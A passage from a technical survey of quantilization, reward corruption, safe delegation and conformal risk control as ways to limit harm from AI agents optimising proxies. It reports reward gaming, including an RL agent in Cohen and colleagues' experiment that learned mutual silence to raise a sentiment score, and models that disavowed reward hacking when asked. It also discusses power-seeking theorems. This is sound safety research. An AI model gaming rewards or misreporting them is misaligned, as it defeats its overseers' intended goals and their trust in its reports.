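subject to x(s,a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1 − γ)·start(s) + γ·Σ x(s′,a′)·Pr(s | s′,a′)

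Σ_a x(s,a) ≤ z·Z₀(s)

The first condition on each state makes the visits consistent with the starting point and the rules of the environment. The second makes z at least the largest ratio of visits. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Computers can solve such programs in polynomial time, so quantilizing here is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

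For example, suppose a delivery robot has three states. It earns 0 at its dock, where it can wait, take the street and earn 0.6, or cut across a building site and earn 1. After either trip it must return to the dock. Human operators wait 75 percent of the time, take the street 22.5 percent and cut across the site 2.5 percent. The results below use η = 0.02 and a discount factor close to 1.

| Policy | Dock | Street | Site | Reward | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
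|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.128 | 1 | 0.108 |
| Quantilal | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.320 | 2.5 | 0.270 |
| Maximiser | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 25 | 0 |

The quantilal policy never waits, and it takes the street nine times out of ten. At the dock it chooses the site four times as often as people do, but it spends only 2.5 times as much of its time at the site, because it is at the dock less often. The ratio for a single choice therefore overstates the danger here, although it understated the danger enormously in the corridor.

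The guarantee covers only penalties assigned to states. To cover the share-trading program, the state would have to record the contents of the file, which would require more than 2^1,000,000 states. Even a polynomial-time algorithm would be impractical with that many states. Designers must therefore decide in advance which features of the past could matter.

### Both bounds in a known environment

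The worst expected cost under both a uniform and an average bound also carries over to visit frequencies. The extension that follows is not from a published source. Suppose each state has a hidden cost between 0 and c, with an average of at most k over the reference policy's visits. The earlier proof used only the fact that expected cost is a weighted sum, so

worst expected cost = min over t ≥ 0 of [tk + c·Σ max(Z(s) − tZ₀(s), 0)]

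Maximising reward minus this cost is again a linear program, with one extra variable for each state.

The theorem about mixing does not carry over to a sequence of decisions. In a single decision, either the maximiser or a quantilizer always has the best guarantee. The proof splits a strategy into two parts and treats each as a strategy, but in a sequence there may be no strategy that produces the corresponding visit frequencies.

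The robot example shows that a mixed policy can have a better guarantee than either the maximiser or the quantilal policy. With k = 0.02 and c = 0.44, the maximiser guarantees 0.273 and the quantilal policy still guarantees 0.270. A policy that takes the site 77.5 percent of the time and the street 22.5 percent of the time guarantees 0.2775. The advantage is small, but designers who know both bounds have to solve the program to find the best policy, because comparing the other two would miss it.

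### When the reward signal is corrupt

Everitt and colleagues also study a sequence of decisions, with a limit on the number of states that display a false reward. Some such limit is essential. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any display could be false, whatever the agent observes is consistent with both a true reward function and the function that replaces every reward r with 1 − r. A policy's total rewards under these two functions add up to the number of steps, so it cannot do well under both. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest regret possible.

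The earlier regret bound for Everitt and colleagues' simple agent, which settles in one state, assumes that good states are common. They admit that agents outside toy problems can rarely earn rewards by staying in one state.

A more general version therefore chooses among policies. The highest-scoring policies might all collect their reward from the same false state, so drawing one of them at random would not be enough. The agent instead looks for separate groups of states, each of which supports a policy. A group supports a policy at level δ if every state in it contributes at least δ divided by the size of the group to that policy's displayed reward. The agent picks a state at random from all the groups together and follows the policy that the state's group supports.

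If the groups contain n states in total and at most m are false, the long-run regret per step is at most 1 − δ(1 − m/n). With δ = 0.5, n = 100 and m = 5, the bound is 0.525. Spreading reward over many states protects the agent, much as the limit on visit ratios does for a quantilal policy. But if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, δ must be low, which makes the bound weak. The agent must also estimate the value of every stationary policy, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is hopeless in practice.

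They tested the simple agent in a grid of 25 tiles. The false tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning, a standard method for learning to maximise displayed reward, took a random action a tenth of the time. The last column gives the reward for choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the false tile, then staying on the chosen tile.

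| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizing agents beat both alternatives nearly everywhere, and by a wide margin when there was more than one goal. Their results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because an agent that settles on one tile gets nearly everything or nearly nothing. The guarantee holds on average over the agent's random choice, but a designer who deploys one agent once gets a single draw.

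In the row for one goal, all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they select the same two tiles and the three agents should have done equally well. The differences between their results are too large to be chance, so the agents in the experiment cannot have matched the one in the theorem. The theorem also did not apply, because at least 20 of the 25 tiles were worth only 0.1, far too many to satisfy its assumption about good states. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the general idea of randomising than for the bound.

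Better feedback can remove the need to randomise. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The robot can never discover the mistake if it learns about a state only while in it, but it can if it is able to ask a person in the kitchen about the shower. If at most m states give false reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward from reports made in more than 2m different states, because the true reports are then a majority. One report from a state known to be reliable is also enough. With such feedback for every state, regret per step tends to zero for the Bayesian agent that failed under ordinary rewards.

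### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Quantilal policies assume that the agent knows how its environment works. An agent that has to learn this by trial and error can make an irreversible mistake. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it destroys long-run value.

In the simplest example there are two possible environments. In the first, action a earns 1 per round, but taking action b even once means earning 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has to guess, and in at least one of them it loses, on average, about half the attainable value or more, which it cannot recover by learning later.

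Most theorems about learning agents avoid this problem either by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Those that use episodes either reset the environment after each episode or compare the agent only with what it could still have achieved. Under that comparison, an agent that has ruined its prospects has no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, which would be unacceptable in surgery or spacecraft control.

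The proposed remedy is an advisor. In each round the agent either acts itself or delegates, in which case the advisor acts and the agent watches. The theorem makes two assumptions about the advisor:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- In every state, it takes an optimal long-run action with a probability of more than some ε.

The second condition can be very weak. If no action is dangerous, an advisor that acts at random satisfies it, so an agent that always delegated to it could do badly. The agent therefore has to learn to do better than its advisor.

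The agent begins with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor, and one of which is true. At regular intervals it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis. It takes each planned action if every hypothesis it has not yet discarded implies that the advisor would sometimes take that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. It learns from everything it observes, and it discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

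The agent then loses at most a share of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) of the attainable value, and the number of delegations is typically of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the lost share falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations rises by about the same factor. So the fraction of the time that the agent needs its advisor approaches zero as the horizon grows, but the bound on the loss falls slowly. That bound also grows faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so moving from 10 hypotheses to 100 raises it more than 30 times.

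The theorem covers finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions, and designers must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor. It also assumes that the agent knows the true reward of each state, so it protects against ignorance of the environment but not against a hidden term in the reward. In a forum discussion, Kosoy describes a variant for corrupt states, where the advisor's input or the channel that carries it is unreliable, but this variant requires the advisor to avoid corrupt states as well as traps.

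The algorithm depends heavily on the advisor avoiding traps perfectly, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the advisor enters a trap by accident once in 100,000 rounds. The agent's test checks only whether the advisor would ever take an action, so the fatal action passes. If a wrong hypothesis recommends it, the agent takes it at once. The test ignores how small the advisor's probability of taking the action is, which a limit on the density ratio would take into account.

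### Beliefs that are sets of distributions

The advisor theorem also requires realizability, meaning that one of the N hypotheses must be exactly right. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, weaken this requirement. Each of their hypotheses gives a convex set of possible outcome distributions for every action, instead of a single distribution. The environment may choose any distribution in the set, may choose a different one each time, and may react to what the agent has done before. A hypothesis is true if the environment always chooses from the set that the hypothesis gives for the agent's action.

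This helps with the earlier example of a fair coin and an agent that considered only 25 and 75 percent as the probability of heads. A hypothesis that the probability lies between the two would be true, though vague. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can predict its own movements and those of objects quite precisely, but can give only a range of possibilities for what people will do.

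The value of a hypothesis is the highest expected reward the agent could guarantee against the worst distribution in the hypothesis's sets. Regret is the shortfall from that value. If several hypotheses are true, an algorithm with low regret earns about as much as the highest of their values, and it can earn more because the real environment may be more favourable than the worst case.

The learning method resembles a prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. A true hypothesis profits when the market's forecasts fall outside its sets. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can win more than that total, which limits how often the forecasts can be badly wrong. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is at least a 99 percent probability that the squared errors (measured by the Hellinger distance between distributions) add up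 to at most about 12 over any number of rounds.

Forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis puts an action's reward at 0.7 or more, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the bettor who bets on that hypothesis makes no money, but the agent is too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist, a bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

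A second part of the algorithm turns the forecasts into decisions by choosing a distribution over actions that either earns well or reveals which hypotheses are false. For tasks that consist of T episodes, each with H steps, S states and A actions, the regret is at most of order

H√(S³AT)

apart from logarithmic factors, provided the rewards in an episode satisfy a condition that roughly limits their expected total to 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Adjusted to the same scale of rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds about S⁷A. With 10 states and 5 actions that is 50 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to √T is an open question.

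These results concern observed rewards, so they do not cover a hidden term either. They also offer little protection against traps that last from one episode to the next. A true hypothesis must allow for everything that could happen after any history, including one in which the agent has already fallen into the trap. In the example with actions a and b, such a hypothesis must allow a reward of 0 for both actions, so its guaranteed value is 0.

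### Towards a joint theorem

Kosoy has proposed using the advisor as the quantilizer's reference policy, which the agent would learn by watching the advisor. The advisor could then make occasional fatal mistakes, but the guarantee would be weaker in two ways. The agent would aim for the value of a quantilal policy instead of an optimal one, and the regret bound would contain an extra term proportional to the rate at which the advisor falls into traps. Kosoy presented this as planned work, and neither of the learning theorems above establishes it.

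A proof would have to resolve at least one conflict between the two parts. An agent can keep its visit ratios low only if it knows how often the advisor visits each state. Estimating a frequency of one in a million takes millions of observations, but the advisor theorem is attractive partly because the agent delegates rarely. The agent must either watch the advisor for much longer or treat every state it has not seen the advisor visit as forbidden and give up some of the reward.

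The agent never observes the hidden term, which adds another difficulty. It can learn the reference policy's visit frequencies from experience, but the bounds k and c have to be supplied from outside the agent. A full theorem would combine those bounds with an unknown environment, an imperfect advisor and hypotheses that are only roughly true. The results described here handle these conditions separately or in pairs.

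Kosoy has also sketched a design that quantilizes over short intervals, with the user's own policy as the baseline. At the end of each interval the user estimates the chance of eventual success, and the AI optimises that estimate. A commenter on the forum post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* argues that quantilizing is safe when it amounts to a slightly lucky imitation of a person, but that repeated steps could produce an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviours to serve its own purposes. Kosoy answers that the AI sets no long-term goal of its own and relies on the user's judgement of expected value in every interval.

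That answer makes a harmful sequence less likely by changing what the AI aims at, but the density ratio still multiplies over a complete sequence. The design can still have a useful guarantee under the stronger assumption from the corridor example. If the user would corrupt the process with a probability of at most one in a million in any interval, the total risk over 1,000 intervals at q = 0.1 is at most 1 percent. But the one-in-a-million limit has to hold in every situation the AI brings about, including those that no user has ever been in.

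## Where the trusted distribution and the bounds come from

The theorems take D, k, c and b as given, but designers have to supply them. Trials can provide evidence about k if designers can sample from D and recognise harm. Trials provide very little evidence about c or b.

### Three candidates for the base distribution

Designers could set D to recorded human behaviour, a model trained to imitate it, or a uniform distribution over every plan the agent could carry out. The same q has very different effects in the three cases.

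Suppose a plan has 20 steps, with 100 options at each step, so there are 10^40 possible plans. A billion of them complete the task, and 99 percent of those are dangerous. The other plans fail and do no harm. People complete the task in 1 percent of their attempts, and only one in a million of their successful plans is dangerous. A learned imitator acts as people do 99.9 percent of the time. The rest of the time it produces a dangerous plan that no person would use and that gets the highest proxy score.

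| Base distribution | q | Completes the task | Chance of a dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | 0.01 | Always | One in a million |
| Learned imitator | 0.01 | Always | 10% |
| Uniform over plans | 0.01 | Almost never | Almost zero |
| Uniform over plans | 10^−31 | Always | 99% |

The quantilizer's theorem holds in every row, but it gives no protection when the trusted distribution is uniform. A plan drawn uniformly has only about a 10^−31 probability of being dangerous, but the agent needs a q of 10^−31 to be useful. The theorem divides the first number by the second, so its upper bound on the probability of a dangerous plan is about 1.

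Rerunning the agent until it produces a useful plan has a similar effect. If only one in a thousand plans from a 0.01-quantilizer is useful, and the designers discard the rest, the density ratio can reach 100,000 instead of 100.

Human behaviour looks best in the table, but it is safe only if the people recorded were not gaming the proxy. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores, where some teachers teach to the test. Someone replies that all the teachers might exploit the measure as far as they can, in which case the top fraction would contain those who did so most successfully.

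### Power-seeking under a uniform distribution

The example assumed that most successful plans were dangerous. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to expect something similar. Seeking power here means moving to states from which an agent could do well by many different objectives, for instance by staying alive and keeping its options open.

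In the simplest case, the video game character Pac-Man can let a ghost kill him, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If an objective rates death highest, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two other objectives that both favour survival. If the three values differ, a maximiser survives under four of the six ways to assign them to the outcomes.

The general theorem concerns any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Suppose that each setting that favours outcomes in set A has n rearrangements that favour outcomes in set B, and that no two such settings share any of these n rearrangements. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The procedure need not maximise anything. For example, Turner and Tadepalli include a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution.

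If 99 of 100 outcomes require power and we assign values to outcomes at random, then by symmetry that quantilizer ends up with one of the 99 in 99 percent of cases, whatever q is. If D is human behaviour and no single plan takes up much of the top fraction, then with values assigned at random the agent chooses power-seeking plans about as often as people do.

These counts are not probabilities for a real task, though, because designers do not assign values at random. A proxy such as money earned might favour power far more than a random objective would, and a proxy for tidying a room might favour it less.

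Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems do not establish the danger that people infer from them. An agent may not pursue power even if it would help with many goals, and an agent that does pursue some power may not go so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. He also told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused on moral grounds.

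The bank example is a good argument for a base distribution that reflects people's scruples, but not for a uniform distribution, under which harm to others does not affect a plan's probability. The chatbot's answer is weaker evidence, since the models in METR's report also disavowed reward hacking when asked about it.

### Meeting a target instead of maximising

In SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise an objective, agents must make the expected total of some quantity equal a target, rather than draw from a top fraction. Many policies usually meet the target, so the agent can choose among them using explicit safety criteria.

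By the project's first theorem, an agent whose model predicts changes of state correctly can meet a target for the expected total if and only if the target lies between the lowest and highest values that any policy can achieve. The proof is simple, because the agent can randomise between the minimising and maximising policies. But an agent that does this with a target for the global temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

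The actual algorithm picks two more moderate actions at each step, one with an expected total at or below the target and one with an expected total at or above it. It randomises between them so that the expected total equals the target, then adjusts the target for the next state.

SatisfIA's example is an agent that buys apples. Walking always gets it to the market, while public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3. Once there, it can buy three apples or six. To get four apples in expectation, the agent can either walk and buy six with probability 1/3 and three otherwise, or take public transport and buy six whenever it arrives in time. The variance in the number of apples is 2 for walking and 8 for public transport, so a criterion that favours predictable results would choose walking. Other proposed criteria include how much the agent changes its environment, how novel its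 behaviour is and its capacity to alter the world drastically.

The counting argument can fail for such criteria, because rearranging the values may no longer turn a cautious choice into a power-seeking one. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also does not apply to an agent that always takes the same action.

The criteria still have to cover the harms that matter. A plan that leaks medical records could be predictable and familiar and have almost no effect on the physical environment. SatisfIA's theorem concerns the stated total and does not limit the hidden cost. An agent that minimised one of the criteria as far as possible would be optimising another proxy. Designers could instead use the criteria to filter D. If 80 percent of D's plans pass, discarding the others multiplies the density ratio by at most 1.25, and the quantilizer's guarantee remains as a second defence.

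### When the base distribution is a learned imitator

Developers of language models rarely have the true distribution of people's behaviour, so they use a model trained to predict it as D. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to such a model while behaving completely differently from the people the model imitates.

Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.005. The imitator is very accurate, since the KL divergence of the person from the imitator is about 0.005 nats, but an agent that copies the imitator exactly has an infinite KL divergence from the person. A quantilizer based on the imitator also has a bounded density ratio to the imitator but an unbounded ratio to the person's behaviour.

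Cohen and colleagues' main theorem explains why an imitator would assign probability to things people never do. Their imitator is an idealised Bayesian that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The theorem applies when the imitator has watched people act for some time and then something unprecedented happens.

For every hypothesis that fits the data, another behaves identically until that event and then switches to pursuing the agent's objective. Both fit the data equally well because the event has never occurred. The second hypothesis has a program that is longer by Δ bits, which must describe the event, the objective, a search for a good policy and one number that the search needs. The imitator must therefore give the switching hypotheses at least about 2^−Δ of its weight. After the event, an agent can adopt a near-optimal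 policy with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, however long it acts.

More data about people helps only by making simple events less likely to be unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

For a quantilizer, the consequence depends on Δ. If Δ were 20 bits, a q of one in a million could let the agent choose the switching policy every time. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the theorem alone would give no reason to worry about a 0.01-quantilizer that makes one choice for its whole lifetime. But an agent that quantilizes 1,000 separate steps at q = 0.5 can reach a density ratio of 2^1000, which is large enough to allow the switching policy.

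The experiment used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. A reinforcement learning agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent received a higher reward when a second model judged the student's reply to be more positive. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent's KL divergence from it was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

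With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few replies, and continuing the mutual silence after that used very little. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85 percent.

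Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a teacher. This is a guess about the training data, but if it is right, the agent's divergence from human behaviour exceeded 10 nats even when its divergence from the model did not. They acknowledge that the experiment does not test the whole theorem, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. But it does show that a per-token limit can be misleading. In longer conversations with the same total limit on divergence, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower.

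Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder.

If the true description of the person is in the set (an assumption called realizability), the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent whose density ratio to the imitator is at most 1/q therefore also has a density ratio to the person of at most 1/q. Cohen and colleagues could not test the algorithm because nobody has a practical version of it.

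Designers can also treat the imitator itself as D and measure k on its output. The theorem then applies without any claim about people. But the measurement covers only the situations in which the designers sampled the imitator, and the problem Cohen and colleagues describe arises in new ones.

### Estimating k from trials

Suppose designers run n independent trials of D and see no catastrophe. If the true catastrophe rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate. For a q-quantilizer the limit rises to 3/(nq), or 0.3 percent when n = 100,000 and q = 0.01.

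Looking only at the trials with the highest proxy scores gives the same answer. About 1,000 of the 100,000 trials fall in the top hundredth, and if none of these was a catastrophe, the limit for the top hundredth is 3/1,000. Designers who fix the threshold in advance therefore need to inspect only those 1,000 trials, which saves a lot of work when trials are hard to inspect and proxy scores are easy to compute.

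Showing that a risk is very low still takes an impractical number of trials. To show that a 0.01-quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most once in a million decisions, designers would need 300 million trials of D, about 3 million of which would fall in the top hundredth.

The calculation also bounds only the frequency of catastrophes. To get k, designers must multiply that bound by the largest possible cost, which the trials do not supply. If a catastrophe could cost at most 10,000, then 100,000 trials without a catastrophe would limit k to 0.3 and the 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost to 30.

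Harms that nobody recognises at the time, such as a bug that will corrupt a database a year later, weaken the result further because those trials are counted as successes. If inspectors detect one catastrophe in ten, the quantilizer's limit rises from 0.3 to 3 percent. If they cannot detect some kind of harm at all, no number of trials can limit its probability.

The trials may also be less independent than they seem. If 100,000 records come from 50 operators, they amount to only 50 trials of whether an operator would accept a bribe. The limit on that rate is about 6 percent, and dividing it by a q of 0.01 gives about 6, which is useless as a limit on a probability because no probability exceeds 1.

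Conditions can change as well. Suppose a situation that made up 1 percent of the trials later becomes the normal case. Only 1,000 trials are then relevant, so the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 30 percent. Sometimes the agent causes the change. If the shop's email agent grants refunds in response to a particular phrase, fraudsters will learn to use it, and the audit of past emails will no longer apply.

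### What conformal methods can certify

Conformal methods use past cases to give a statistical guarantee about the next one, without assuming a particular model of the data. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extends them from prediction errors to any bounded loss that falls as a system becomes more cautious.

In the shop, the setting could be how certain the agent must be before it grants a refund. Raising it can only reduce mistaken refunds. With n past cases, a largest possible loss of B and a tolerated average loss of α, the designers choose the least cautious setting at which

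(total loss in the past cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The B in the formula allows for the worst possible result in the next case. With B = £200, α = £2 and 999 past emails, the total past loss can be at most £1,800. The expected loss on the next email is then at most £2.

This requires exchangeable cases, which means that every order of the past cases and the next one is equally likely. The maximum possible loss, B, must also be known in advance. Even if no past case shows any loss, n + 1 must be at least B/α, so a maximum loss of 10,000 and a tolerated average loss α of 0.01 require about a million cases. Finally, the loss must never increase as caution increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

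Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study how an agent should act on a prediction set, a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. They prove that an agent that wants a high-probability guarantee, and knows only this about the set, should choose the action with the best worst-case result within the set. The agent also gets a certificate, a value that its actual result will meet or exceed with probability at least 1 − α.

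The certificate does not limit how bad the results are in the cases it doesn't cover. If a treatment is worth 0.9 in 99 percent of cases and −1,000 in the rest, a certificate with α = 0.01 can still guarantee 0.9, although the expected value is about −9.1. The probability is also an average over cases, so the certificate may fail far more often for some kinds of patient. Most importantly here, the agent must know how good each action is under each outcome, so the method allows for uncertainty about the outcome but not for a hidden term in the value.

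### Selecting by proxy score breaks the guarantee

If the past actions came from D but the agent chooses its next action by proxy score, the next action is not exchangeable with the past ones. The average cost in the trials can then be far below the agent's, as in the earlier example where only the top hundredth of actions were costly.

For a fixed strategy, the remedy is to weight each past case by its density ratio. A quantilizer gives the same weight to every trial in the top fraction and none to the others, so the adjusted estimate is

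(total cost in the top fraction + B)/(number of trials in the top fraction + 1)

With 1,000 clean trials in the top fraction and B = 1, this is about 0.1 percent. It is lower than the earlier 0.3 percent because it concerns the average risk, while the earlier figure is a limit that holds with 95 percent confidence.

Designers introduce a separate error when they use the same data to choose a strategy and to estimate how often it causes harm. Suppose 20 strategies each cause harm 2 percent of the time, and the designers test each on 100 separate cases. There is a 94 percent chance that at least one shows no harm, and the designers would pick that one.

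Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address both errors. They start with a safe policy and an optimised one, and cap how much more often the agent may take an action than the safe policy does. The cap β plays much the same role as 1/q, but the data determine it. The algorithm raises β from a cautious value and stops before the first one at which the weighted risk, adjusted for a possible loss of B, exceeds α. The expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

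α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if a different case replaced one of the cases in the data. With B = 1, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.069. If α is one in a million, ε must be of that order too, or the second term dominates.

The method needs a policy whose true risk is already at most α. For a catastrophic risk, that is most of what the designers wanted to establish. The method also needs exact action probabilities, a stable mix of situations and observed losses. In one experiment, a model proposed sequences for a synthetic version of molecular design. Without control, over 80 percent of its proposals became infeasible. Limiting the failure rate, even to a level above 60 percent, slightly improved the best result found because the model wasted fewer tests. The experiment provides useful evidence about frequent, harmless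 failures but little evidence about rare disasters.

The theorem's weights are calculated by summing over every possible order of the data, and 20 cases have more than 10^18 orders, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out that the theory does not cover this approximation and propose another. They also replace the original guarantee, which limits only the average risk across data sets. An average risk of 1 percent could mean no risk for 99 data sets and certain failure for the hundredth. Their method adds a margin for the largest underestimate of risk among the candidate policies. The chosen policy's risk then exceeds α with probability at most δ, but only in the limit of many rounds.

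*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which concerns controllers for physical systems, notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid after the policy is updated. It adds an allowance for the change, based on an assumed limit on how much a policy update can alter the results.

### Why sampling cannot supply c and b

The uniform bound c depends on the worst action, and a sample provides little information about that action. Suppose the largest overstatement in 1,000 trials is 0.3. The probability that the next draw from D exceeds it is at most 1 in 1,001, but the trials don't limit the size of the excess, which may be very large if the errors are heavy-tailed. The bound also has to cover actions that D never produces.

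Angelopoulos and colleagues mention that a transformation such as the inverse tangent turns any unbounded loss into a bounded one. The theorem then applies, but to the average of the transformed loss instead of the original. The transformation gives a loss of 100 and a loss of a million almost the same value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million has an expected loss of 1,000, but after the transformation the expected loss is about 0.0016.

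The upside bound b is also hard to set because people rarely look for benefits they did not intend. If a nurse's double-check prevents a death once in 10,000 doses, an audit of 1,000 doses has a 90 percent chance of including no such case, and the auditors may conclude that the check achieves nothing. Designers could measure the average overstatement under D instead of b, but doing so has all the problems of estimating k.

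Designers therefore have to derive c and b from the structure of the task, as the shop can derive c from its £200 limit on refunds. It is harder to derive b this way because organisations don't install controls to limit unexpected benefits. Designers can make b finite by defining V narrowly, such as the effect on the shop's accounts, but the guarantee then covers only that effect.
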